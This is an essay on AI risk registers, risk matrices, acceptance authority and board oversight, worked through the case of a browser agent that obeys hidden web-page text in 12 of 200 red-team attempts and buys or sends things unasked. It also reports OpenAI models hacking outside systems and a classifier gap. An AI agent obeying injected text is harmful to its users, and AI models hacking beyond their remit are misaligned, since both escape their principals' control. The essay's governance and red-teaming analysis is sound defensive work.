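The template from Quinn and colleagues has columns for a description, category, likelihood, impact, overall exposure, response, cost, owner, priority and status. Longer material, such as assumptions and schedules, can go into a linked "risk detail record", which keeps the register short enough to read. An AI company should keep the evidence, the existing safeguards and the deadline in the register itself, because a product owner and a red team are likely to disagree about them.

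The scenario describes how the harm would come about. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) builds it from four parts: something of value, a threat to it, a weakness that the threat can exploit, and the consequences. Quinn and colleagues point out that a manager who is "worried about floods" has not given anyone enough to analyse. A storm surge that floods the data centre, damages file servers and interrupts business is specific enough to estimate. "Prompt injection", the usual name for attacks like the hidden text, is also too vague to analyse.

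The cause is the weakness itself. It should have its own field because other products may share it. If the company also sells an assistant that reads email, a stranger might take control of that assistant in the same way by sending it a message.

The owner is accountable for keeping the risk within limits. This should be one named person with the authority to assign engineers, since it is hard to hold a whole department to a deadline.

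Every entry should give likelihood and impact over the same stated period. Otherwise a monthly figure will look smaller than a yearly figure for the same risk. Impact should include secondary losses, such as regulatory fines or customers who leave.

Existing safeguards are easy to count twice. If the company's filter was on during the 200 attempts, the 6% failure rate already includes its effect, so the owner should not lower the likelihood again to account for the filter.

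The residual risk field should separate the current risk from the risk the company expects after it finishes the planned work, because people who start using the agent on launch day face the current risk.

The NIST guidance lists four basic treatments for a risk. The company can avoid the risk by launching an agent that cannot buy or send anything, or mitigate it by making the agent ask first. It can also transfer part of the risk through insurance, which can pay for refunds but cannot restore customers' trust, or it can accept the risk.

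The deadline applies to the treatment, and the evidence field points to the tests. The status might be open, accepted until a set date, or closed. Quinn and colleagues suggest that before archiving a risk, an organisation should look for data showing that the fix has worked over time. It should also check the archive for risks that have come back.

### From 12 failures to a likelihood

The red team measured how often the agent obeyed hidden text that was already on the page. To estimate how many agents an attacker would hijack, the company also needs to know how often agents visit such pages.

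NIST gives an example with the same two steps. A health organisation estimates a 70% chance that a hacking group will target its records and a 30% chance, based partly on internal testing, that the attack would succeed. Multiplying the two gives a 21% chance of a successful attack. That attack would cost between $1.3 million and $2.5 million, so the expected loss is between $273,000 and $525,000.

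Nobody at the browser-agent company knows how many web pages carry hidden text aimed at agents, so the entry has to include an assumption. If the agent has 100,000 users in its first year and reads 10,000 pages for each of them, it will make a billion page visits. If one visit in a million is to a hostile page, that makes 1,000 hostile visits. At a success rate of 6%, attackers will hijack the agent about 60 times.

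| Share of visits that are hostile | Hostile pages met in a year | Hijacks at 6% | Hijacks at 3.5–10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 6 | 4–10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 60 | 35–100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 600 | 350–1,000 |

Uncertainty about the test result changes the estimate by a factor of about three, while uncertainty about how common hostile pages are changes it by a factor of 100. Another 600 attempts on the test pages would therefore improve the estimate very little. The company would learn more by scanning the pages that agents visit during a pilot. If it scanned about 3 million visits and found no hidden text, it could be fairly confident that the rate was below one in a million for the kinds of hidden text its scanner can detect.

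The company also has to decide whether "likelihood" means the chance that a particular user is hijacked or the chance that any user is. At a rate of 60 hijacks a year among 100,000 people, each user's chance is 0.06%, which sounds negligible, but the company is practically certain to have at least one hijack.

Attacks may also arrive unevenly. If an attacker doctored a popular page that 5,000 users' agents visited in a day, about 300 hijacks could happen before anyone noticed. Hidden text would become more common if criminals found that it worked.

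For the impact, suppose a hijack costs its victim about $500, with a plausible range of $100 to $2,500. The central estimates then give a loss of $30,000 a year. Multiplying the lowest figures gives $350 a year and multiplying the highest gives $2.5 million, but the figures are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

A Monte Carlo simulation, one of the methods NIST describes, deals with this by repeatedly drawing a random value for each input. If each of the three ranges has a 95% chance of containing the true figure, and the inputs are independent and vary symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, about 95% of the results would fall between $1,700 and $520,000. The average would be about $86,000, nearly three times the central estimate, because the high results are much further from that estimate than the low ones.

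With these assumptions, the complete entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A stranger puts hidden text on a web page. The agent obeys it while working in a user's accounts, and sends a message or buys something the user did not want. The user loses money or privacy. |
| Cause | The model receives page text and the user's instructions together, and the agent can act without asking. |
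| Owner | The browser agent's product owner, by name |
| Likelihood | About 60 hijacks in the first year (range 4 to 1,000). Assumes 100,000 users, 10,000 page visits each, and one hostile visit in a million (range one in 10 million to one in 100,000). |
| Impact | About $500 per hijack (range $100 to $2,500). This is a guess, and leaves out fines and lost customers. |
| Existing safeguards | Filter for known attack phrases. It was on during the test, so the 6% includes it. |
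| Residual risk | Today: central estimate $30,000 a year, average $86,000, range $1,700 to $520,000. Target after treatment: five hijacks a year or fewer. |
| Treatment | Mitigate: the agent asks its user before it sends or buys anything. |
| Deadline | Two working days before launch |
| Evidence | 12 failures in 200 attempts, with the date, model version and test pages. The working attack is in a restricted file. |
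| Status | Open. Red team hold in place; retest not started. |

The 6% failure rate is the only measured figure behind the likelihood and impact. The others are assumptions, but anyone who disagrees can see which figure to challenge.

### How a grid can rank risks in the wrong order

Many organisations replace estimates like these with two scores from 1 to 5, one for likelihood and one for impact. They multiply the scores and colour the result green, yellow or red. The resulting grid, often called a risk matrix, is quick to fill in and easy to read. However, Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

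A risk register that multiplies a probability score by an impact score can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, probability and impact might each be measured from 0 to 1, with each scale divided into five equal steps scored 1 to 5. A risk with a probability of 0.21 and an impact of 0.41 then scores 2 × 3 = 6, while a risk with a probability of 0.19 and an impact of 0.59 scores 1 × 3 = 3. If the size of a risk is its probability times its impact, the first has a size of 0.086 and the second 0.112, so the first is almost a quarter smaller despite having twice the score.

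Finer steps would reduce the problem but could not remove it. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. Combinations of probability and impact that have the same product lie on a downward-sloping curve, while the cells of a grid have only horizontal and vertical edges. The curves therefore cut through the cells, so some risks in a higher-rated cell are smaller than some in a lower-rated cell.

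Very different risks can also get the same score. If the lowest impact score covers any yearly loss under $1 million, an agent that costs its users $30,000 a year gets the same impact score as one that costs them $900,000. Cox found that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%.

Grids do worst when the frequent risks tend to be mild and the rare ones severe, which is a common pattern. Cox called them potentially "worse than useless" in such cases, because choosing at random would give better decisions. On a two-by-two grid split at 0.5, a risk with probability 0.6 and impact 0.15 rates medium because its probability is in the upper half. A risk with probability 0.4 and impact 0.35 rates low, even though its probability times impact is 0.14, compared with 0.09 for the medium risk. In both cases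 probability and impact add up to 0.75, and among risks with that sum, the grid gets every comparison between a medium and a low risk wrong.

Whether a register uses 5 or 1 as the worst score can change which risk ranks higher. The Society of Petroleum Engineers listed this "ranking reversal" among the flaws of risk matrices in its summary of a review of 30 papers that promoted them as best practice. Suppose each risk has two scores, which are multiplied. If 5 is the worst score, a risk with two 3s gets 9 and outranks a risk with a 2 and a 4, which gets 8. If 1 is the worst score, the 3s stay the same and the 2 and 4 become a 4 and a 2. The products are still 9 and 8, but the lower one is now worse, so the second risk ranks higher.

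Different users may also give opposite ratings to the same risk, as Cox warned. For the browser agent, a product owner considering one user's 0.06% chance would rate the likelihood 1, while a red team considering the company's near certainty would rate it 5.

A company can still reasonably use a grid to separate the largest risks from the smallest, but not to decide which of two middling findings to fix before launch. Cox's theorem, as Eight to Late explains it, includes colouring rules that ensure every red risk is larger than every green one. On a three-by-three grid, only the top right cell can be red, and the left column and bottom row must be green. But the rules don't guarantee the order of yellow risks. Quinn and colleagues include a grid in their guidance but prefer numbers where the data allow.

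### Ranges, assumptions and thresholds

It is better to start with ranges, which NIST says some specialists consider more helpful and probably more accurate than single figures. Ranges still need to be calculated carefully. In one of NIST's examples, security leaders put the chance of an attack on a payroll system at 50–70% and the loss at $1.7 million to $2.4 million. NIST suggests recording the exposure as $1.02 million to $1.44 million, but that uses only the average chance of 60%. Using the full 50–70% range gives an exposure of $850,000 to $1.68 million.

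NIST also recommends comparing old estimates with what later happened, a practice it describes as routine in finance but rare in cybersecurity. The browser-agent company could do this after six months and replace its guess about hostile pages with a count. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) moves further away from scoring. It describes a tool, then in development, based on fully quantitative methods and attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker has to complete.

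A company needs thresholds to decide when an estimate calls for action. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting them before seeing the results. The company first chooses a risk tolerance, which is the level of risk it commits not to exceed. It then chooses key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work.

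Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold. If the risk indicator reaches the first, the control indicator must reach the second. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, needs a specified level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the company can't meet the control threshold, it must pause development until it can.

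Choosing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third. Suppose the browser-agent company tolerates five hijacks a year. Its risk indicator is the number of hostile pages that agents meet, and its control indicator is the share of attacks that succeed. The calculation is then simple:

highest acceptable success rate = tolerated hijacks ÷ hostile pages met

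With 1,000 hostile pages a year, the limit is 0.5%, and showing that the system meets it takes about 600 attempts with no successful attack. With 5,000 hostile pages, the limit drops to 0.1% and the test needs about 3,000 such attempts. Because the company agreed to the formula in advance, the product owner cannot decide after a bad result that 6% is acceptable.

Campos and colleagues propose recording the indicators and the links between them in the register, where all employees could see them. They concede that it is still difficult to quantify the link between a model's capabilities and real harm. This is easier for hijacked browser agents, which a company can count, than for biological weapons.

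The paper also says that regulators should ideally set the tolerance. The US aviation regulator, for example, limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. AI developers had not set explicit tolerances of this kind when the paper appeared.

Indicators can also become misleading once people work towards them, so the red team should withhold some of its test pages from the engineers who train the agent.

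### Who may accept a risk

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by an authorised person to proceed with a known residual risk. The authority required usually rises with the possible impact, according to NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025). The owner of a low-impact system might approve its safeguards alone, while a larger risk needs more oversight. NIST adds that many security incidents became notorious because senior leaders did not know that managers below them had accepted serious risks.

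The browser-agent company could divide the authority as follows:

| Possible harm | Who may accept the risk | Longest term |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance that the user can undo | Product owner | 6 months |
| Loss of money or privacy for some users | Named executive outside the product line | 3 months |
| Serious injury, or losses for many users at once | Chief executive, after informing the board's safety committee | 1 month |
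| Harm above the limits in the safety framework | Nobody | None |

The executive would have to sign to accept the risk of hidden text that triggers purchases. The product owner should not be able to accept that risk, because users would bear most of the loss. The red team's severity rating should decide which row applies. Otherwise, the owner could keep the decision by rating a theft as minor.

A company can also accept a risk without anyone signing for it. If it cannot adequately treat an unacceptable risk within the reporting period, NIST regards the risk as implicitly accepted and the company's tolerance as temporarily changed. This happens when a product launches before a planned fix is ready. If the agent goes on sale now and the confirmation step is added three months later, the company has accepted about 15 hijacks, even if the status is marked "in progress". US government agencies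 can list such work in a formal plan with milestones, but under NIST's guidance, a private company is accepting the risk until the fix is in place.

NIST also presents finances as a normal factor in deciding which risks to accept. It mentions that risk owners might accept some risks near the end of a fiscal quarter to reduce expenses and boost profits, then fully treat the same risks in better times. That may be reasonable when the company would bear the loss, but less so when the loss falls on a user, such as one whose agent buys the wrong thing.

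### Expiry dates and repeated renewals

A risk acceptance needs an expiry date because the facts behind it change. If the agent grows from 100,000 users to a million, the same failure rate leads to about 600 hijacks a year instead of 60, and the executive who accepted the original risk may not accept the higher one.

It also needs a reopening condition, because circumstances can change before the expiry date. For the hidden-text attack, the company could reopen the decision if it confirms a hijack, if the number of users doubles, or if hostile pages exceed one visit in 500,000. It should also reopen the decision before giving the agent a new power, such as moving money between bank accounts.

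When a risk acceptance expires, the company should switch off the affected feature unless someone with the right authority renews the acceptance. If the acceptance continued until somebody objected, the expiry date would only be a reminder.

Repeated renewals can make a known danger seem routine. Suppose the company notices only one hijack in 20, because odd purchases are hard to trace. If the estimate of 60 hijacks a year is right, about 15 happen each quarter, and the company notices an average of 0.75. The chance that it notices none is 47%. A quarter with no noticed hijacks is therefore weak evidence of safety, but an executive deciding whether to sign a renewal will probably take it as good news.

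After several quarters without an incident, the risk seems safe, and anyone who wants to reopen the decision to accept it has to explain what has changed. NASA's managers came to see the foam falling from the shuttle in much the same way.

A renewal should therefore be harder to get than the original acceptance. The form should show when the company first accepted the risk and how many times it has renewed the acceptance. The owner should have to supply new evidence, such as a search of the agent's logs for unreported hijacks, because a lack of complaints is not enough. A second renewal should need a signature from the next level up. After that, the company should fix the weakness, withdraw the feature or openly raise its risk tolerance.

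These rules create work, so if a company applied them to hundreds of minor risks, people would sign off on them in a hurry. The company could review minor risks once a year and keep the short terms for risks to users' money, privacy or safety.

### Acceptance under OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers much larger harms but includes some of the same protections. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold, which work much like reopening conditions. It also allows for safety margins, and has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. It regards a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

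For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. Its examples include further training that changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses and a serious incident. Every six months, it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code.

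OpenAI sets no expiry date when it accepts a risk. The six-monthly decision is about updating a report, so the model can stay on sale without anyone accepting the risk again. The exemption for unchanged capabilities is especially weak because hidden text could become ten times as common on the web while a model's capabilities stayed the same. OpenAI's promise to respond when the basis for acceptance changes might cover this, but only if someone monitors how common such attacks are.

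The framework also leaves the question of who signs to the Preparedness Framework, which gives the decision to the chief executive or a delegate.

### What a register misses

A risk register can contain only risks that somebody has identified, and NIST warns that any risk an organisation fails to identify will be missing from the later analysis. Vague concerns, such as the unease of OpenAI's testers about the GPT-4o update, are also hard to enter because they include no scenario to rate. A company could record unexplained behaviour with an owner and a deadline before rating it.

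Campos and colleagues recommend finding unknown risks through open-ended red teaming, in which testers are not limited to a list of known dangers. In one of their examples, a developer might check whether a model learned dangerous biology during training but overlook that the model can now read long documents, and so can pick up the same knowledge from material it receives during use. Discovering this would require the developer to revise its whole estimate of the risk.

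Combinations of small findings are also easy to miss when each finding has its own row. Quinn and colleagues suggest that a register listing a website failure and a help-desk failure may need a third entry for both happening at once. NIST cites the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, in which several moderate events developed into a national emergency.

At the browser-agent company, the red team might find that hidden text sometimes controls the agent, that the agent can open saved passwords, and that its activity log omits the pages it visited. The password and log findings might get low ratings when judged separately, but all three together would let a stranger steal passwords and leave the company unable to trace the attack. Managers who read only the top of a list sorted by rating would miss those two findings. Somebody should regularly read the whole register and look for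 findings that would help the same attacker.

The most awkward problem is that the owner of a risk may also rate it, and a product owner can get a lower rating without falsifying a test. With the same 12 failures in 200 attempts, the owner could assume that one visit in 10 million is hostile and that a hijack costs $100. The expected loss then falls from $30,000 a year to $600, and both assumptions are still within the ranges in the entry. Quinn and colleagues allow organisations to set a minimum level of exposure for the register, so a $600 risk might not appear in it.

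Risk owners may understate risks without meaning to. NIST lists overconfidence and the wish to conform with colleagues among the biases that distort risk estimates, and recommends collecting experts' views individually. Campos and colleagues write that managers at each level also have incentives to report good news, so senior management may receive only a small fraction of the information it needs.

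The register should therefore show the red team's rating beside the owner's, and record who made each assumption, why they made it, and every later change. The executive who must accept the risk would then see that the $600 and $30,000 figures came from the same test, and could ask the owner why they expect hostile pages to be so rare.

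## What reaches the board and who checks it

The executive who must sign for the browser agent's risk can open the register and compare two ratings of the same finding, but directors seldom do. They meet every month or two and mostly read papers that managers prepare. What they know about a red team's work therefore depends on who writes the summary and whether anyone outside management checks it.

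### What a board can do that managers cannot

A board can dismiss the chief executive. Everyone else who handles a finding works directly or indirectly for the chief executive, so only directors can safely tell the chief executive that the company has taken too much risk. Directors also set the chief executive's pay and can keep it from depending on launch dates. They can hire lawyers or testers who report only to them, and at some companies, including OpenAI, they can reverse a launch.

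Directors have little time and often lack expertise. Someone who gives a company 25 days a year can't rerun 200 attacks and shouldn't try to settle an argument about how a filter works. Directors are better at noticing what changes from quarter to quarter, such as one product owner repeatedly missing deadlines or an executive lifting every hold. They can also compare what managers promised in March with what had happened by September, which managers can't do independently because they made the promises.

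### What a useful board report contains

For this purpose, one page a quarter is enough. Suppose the browser agent has been on sale for six months and the company has several other products:

| Item | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Severe findings still open | 3, the oldest 140 days old | 9, the oldest 230 days old |
| Severe findings removed from the list | 2 fixed and retested | None fixed, 2 given a milder rating |
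| Accepted risks | 4, all in date | 6, of which 2 have expired |
| Holds lifted over the red team's objection | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Deadlines missed | 2 of 8 | 5 of 9 |
| Tests cut short | None | Hidden-text retest stopped after 80 of 600 attempts |

The page gives the age of the oldest finding because an average can mislead. Last quarter's three findings were 100, 120 and 140 days old, an average of 120. Ninety days later all three are still open, along with six new ones that are each 10 days old. The average age has fallen to 77 days even though nobody has fixed anything.

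The board's report also needs a separate line for findings removed from the severe list. Engineers may have fixed a finding, or someone may have decided it was only moderate, and a count of open severe findings doesn't show which happened.

Each accepted risk should come with the name of the person who signed for it, so that directors know whom to ask. The two expired acceptances deserve the most attention, because if the features are still switched on, the company is running a risk that nobody has currently agreed to. For each overruled objection, directors should get a few sentences in the objector's own words alongside the executive's reasons for going ahead. They don't have to decide who was right each time, but they should want to know why all four objections were overruled.

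Missed deadlines and shortened tests are easy to leave out of a board report because they are things that didn't happen. If the agent resisted all 80 attacks in the shortened retest, managers could truthfully report that it passed every one. But that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.7%, and the company's limit was 0.5%.

Reports to the board should include small lapses too. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. It judged the added risk to be minimal, and that may well be right. But if directors never hear of such short delays, they can't know whether they would be told of one lasting months.

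Grading the evidence behind each claim also helps. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes six grades: documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted and unknown. The browser agent's 6% failure rate would count as tested. The assumption that one page visit in a million is hostile would count as asserted, so under Janssen's scheme the board should not base a decision on it. Whether anyone has already hijacked a customer's agent is unknown, and Janssen would treat that gap as a finding.

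### How three honest summaries can hide a finding

Before the launch, the researcher's write-up of the hidden-text attack passed through three people on its way to the directors. Each of them wrote something true:

| Writer and reader | Text |
|---|---|
| Researcher's original | In 12 of 200 attempts, with the filter on, the agent obeyed hidden text. It can buy things without asking the user. Nobody has tested a fix. |
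| Red team lead to security chief | The agent obeyed hidden text in 6% of attempts on pages we built to attack it. Engineers are adding a confirmation step. |
| Security chief to chief executive | Testing found a prompt-injection weakness under adversarial conditions. A fix is under way. |
| Chief executive to board | Red-teaming found no serious problem that we are not already fixing. |

The lead left out that the filter was on, so the security chief may assume that the filter will lower the 6%. The phrase about pages "we built to attack it" is accurate but makes the danger sound artificial. The security chief dropped the 6% figure. The last line omits both the weakness and the fact that the agent can spend a user's money.

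Each writer kept the planned fix, even though it was the least certain part, because a busy reader's next question is always what the company is doing about the problem. This could happen without anyone lying or even wanting a quick launch. The chief executive may have had to fit 40 findings into half a page.

For severe findings, the easiest remedy is to give directors the researcher's original sentences, including the numbers, above anything management wants to add. The red team lead should read the final page before it goes out. Janssen, a consultant, would let management correct factual errors in a red team's report but not delete, soften or rewrite its findings. Management's response would go in a separate document, and the report would record any refusal by managers to give the team access to something. Janssen designed these rules for large strategic decisions about adopting AI, and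 nobody has yet tested them on real boards, but the rule against softening would be easy to try.

Directors can also check for themselves how findings are summarised. Once a quarter, one of them could pick a finding at random and read every version of it, from the researcher's notes to the line in the board papers. This takes about an hour. Managers will probably summarise more carefully if they know a director may check.

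### The duty to oversee in Delaware law

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law requires directors to oversee the company. The modern form of this duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company. Directors breach the duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings.

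Courts applied the duty sparingly until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream, so contamination was the most obvious danger it faced. In 2015 a listeria outbreak from its products killed three people. The company recalled all its products on sale and laid off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder sued the directors, a lower court dismissed the case, and the Delaware Supreme Court revived it.

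Blue Bell's board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received increasingly worrying test results in the years before the deaths, but nothing in the board's minutes showed that directors had heard about them. Before the outbreak, the minutes mentioned food safety only once, to record that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court said neither fact showed that the directors themselves had tried to monitor a risk it called "mission critical".

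In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery reached a similar conclusion about Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. No board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. Managers chose when to tell directors about safety and usually gave them good news, while employees' safety complaints had no route to the board. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn also found that the first crash was a warning, which the directors had treated largely as a publicity and litigation problem. She let the shareholders' case against them continue.

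Both boards did receive the information that managers thought worth passing on, much as the browser-agent company's directors heard about the fix. No Delaware court appears to have applied these rulings to an AI developer, but a company that sells little except AI models would struggle to argue that their safety is a side issue.

### Why oversight claims are hard to win

The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings decided only that the shareholders had alleged enough for their cases to proceed. Both cases then settled, Boeing's for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. No court found that the directors had broken the law.

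Shareholders who bring such a claim have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. The judge in *Caremark* called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and courts still dismiss most of these cases early. The Court of Chancery dismissed one against SolarWinds' directors in 2022. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's software and used it to get into government and corporate networks. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack. The court reasoned that the board had given committees responsibility for the subject, and that poor reporting by those committees did not amount to bad faith. The directors also hadn't let the company break the law, and had at worst managed a business risk badly.

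The difference between breaking the law and managing a risk badly could matter a great deal for AI. A browser agent that obeys hidden text may be a business risk, like SolarWinds' weak security, even if the flaw is serious. But California now requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so directors who know that managers are skipping a promised test might be knowingly tolerating a breach of law. That should make a claim against them easier to bring, though no court has tested the idea.

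The duty also protects the company more than the public. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, for losses the company has suffered. A user whose AI agent bought the wrong thing can't sue this way, and shareholders have little to sue over if a launch harms people outside the company but makes money.

Keeping alarming findings out of board papers could hurt directors in court. In the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, the judges treated the absence of safety discussions from the records as evidence against the directors. A lawyer might still advise leaving such findings out, because since March 2025 shareholders who want to inspect a company's records before suing can usually get only formal documents, such as minutes and board papers.

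Executives have a version of the duty as well. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers must watch for warning signs in their own areas and report them upwards. A head of safety who knows about a severe finding and lets it be reduced to a reassuring line could, in principle, be liable.

### What OpenAI's board heard before November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Former directors and journalists have since described several times when the board received wrong or incomplete information about safety.

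The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey gives the most detailed account in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman. In the winter of 2022, the board was considering three contentious additions to GPT-4. Altman told the directors that the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved all three. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

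Around the same time, the board learned by chance of Microsoft's unapproved GPT-4 test in India. According to Hagey, an employee mentioned it in a hallway to an independent director who was leaving a six-hour board meeting where nobody had raised it. Hagey also reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had excused a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from the joint board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that impression.

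Toner made a broader accusation on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said Altman had repeatedly given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI, leaving directors unable to judge how well those processes worked.

OpenAI disputes that safety concerns led to the dismissal. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, responded to the podcast by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review, so outsiders can't see how WilmerHale assessed the individual episodes. Several of the people who described them had fallen out with Altman. The India test is the best supported episode because Microsoft has confirmed it.

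The WilmerHale finding and the former directors' accounts can both be true. A board can lose trust in a chief executive over what he said about safety approvals, even if the approvals concerned fairly minor features.

The directors relied on Altman to tell them what the joint safety board had approved, when that board could have sent them its own list. They were badly informed as a result, whether he meant to mislead them or misremembered the approvals. They learned the truth because Toner asked for paperwork and because an employee happened to meet a director in a hallway.

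A second person reporting to the board helps only if that person has separate access to the facts. If two people each leave out one serious problem in five, and their omissions are unrelated, the board will miss only one in 25. If one repeats what the other said, the board will still miss one in five. The head of the red team should therefore meet the directors without the chief executive present at least twice a year, and bring the team's own figures.

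The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Directors who depend on executives for information are unlikely to hear about warnings that those executives have dismissed.

### The powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

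A second body at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can ask questions. The Trust helps choose the company's directors, and version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 29 April 2026, gave it three powers over safety reporting.

Anthropic must now brief the trust regularly on model training, tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and risk analysis. The trust can also demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, the company's periodic account of how dangerous its models are. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the reviewers it selects, whether or not the trust asked for the review.

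Approval of reviewers is probably the most useful of these, because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick lenient ones. Anthropic has also set limits on whom it may propose. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people can't be close to anyone who works there. Anthropic is also meant to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on pleasing AI developers. Reviewers have to keep trade secrets but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

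The trust has something close to a veto in one situation. If a major part of Anthropic's reason for going ahead with a risky model is that competitors' models already create much of the danger, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. In all other cases, the trust receives the report after executives have approved it.

The trust still depends heavily on Anthropic for its briefings, and it can approve or reject only the reviewers Anthropic proposes. Outside reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of when the directors and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so the directors will normally read management's account before anyone has checked it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before then. The board also needs only to consult the trust before changing the policy, so it could take these powers away.

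### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has examined two of Anthropic's reports. Both times it looked at whether AI is speeding up the company's research. Such a speedup could bring on every other danger sooner.

In May, METR (2026) published its review of the relevant section of the February report. It questioned Anthropic's use of a staff survey as evidence, because METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. The review seems to have had some effect, since METR wrote one version about the report as it stood in late April and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

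Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, ran to 186 pages, according to a blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quoted the company's view that AI had made its research significantly faster but had probably not doubled its speed.

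In November, after seeing internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration.

The two estimates measure slightly different things. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared the models' recent progress with their earlier progress. METR's figure also describes October, and the August report covered the period up to July. But METR, which had access to Anthropic's own data, thought the August report was too reassuring even at the time it was published.

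Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it means only METR and some Anthropic staff can check the most important part of the argument.

On 10 November Anthropic announced, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said this judgment was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The July version of the policy requires outside review when a Risk Report covers models past that threshold and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. Anthropic promises a new report at least every six months, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027. If it is as heavily redacted as METR's evidence was, Anthropic should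 have to show every section to at least one outside reviewer, though it may divide the sections among several.

An outside reviewer can't catch everything. In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed that its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, had a gap that no one noticed for eleven months. During that time, anyone at Anthropic who told the directors that the filters were working could have been wrong without knowing it. The directors would have needed dated evidence that someone had recently tested the filters.

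### Grades for companies' safety frameworks

Outside reviews like METR's are still rare, but more companies can be compared by what they have promised to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from the risk-management framework by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, which draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

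For each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if the company never mentioned the practice, to 100%, if its commitment was exemplary. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher graded the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. Governance made up a quarter of the total score, and the rest covered identifying, analysing and treating risks.

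The governance scores below come from a version updated in 2026. The table also includes two of the criteria behind them: whether a board committee oversees risk, and whether internal auditors check how the company manages it.

| Company | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 10% or less | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% |
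| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Amazon | 21% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Naver | 18% | 90% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 10% |
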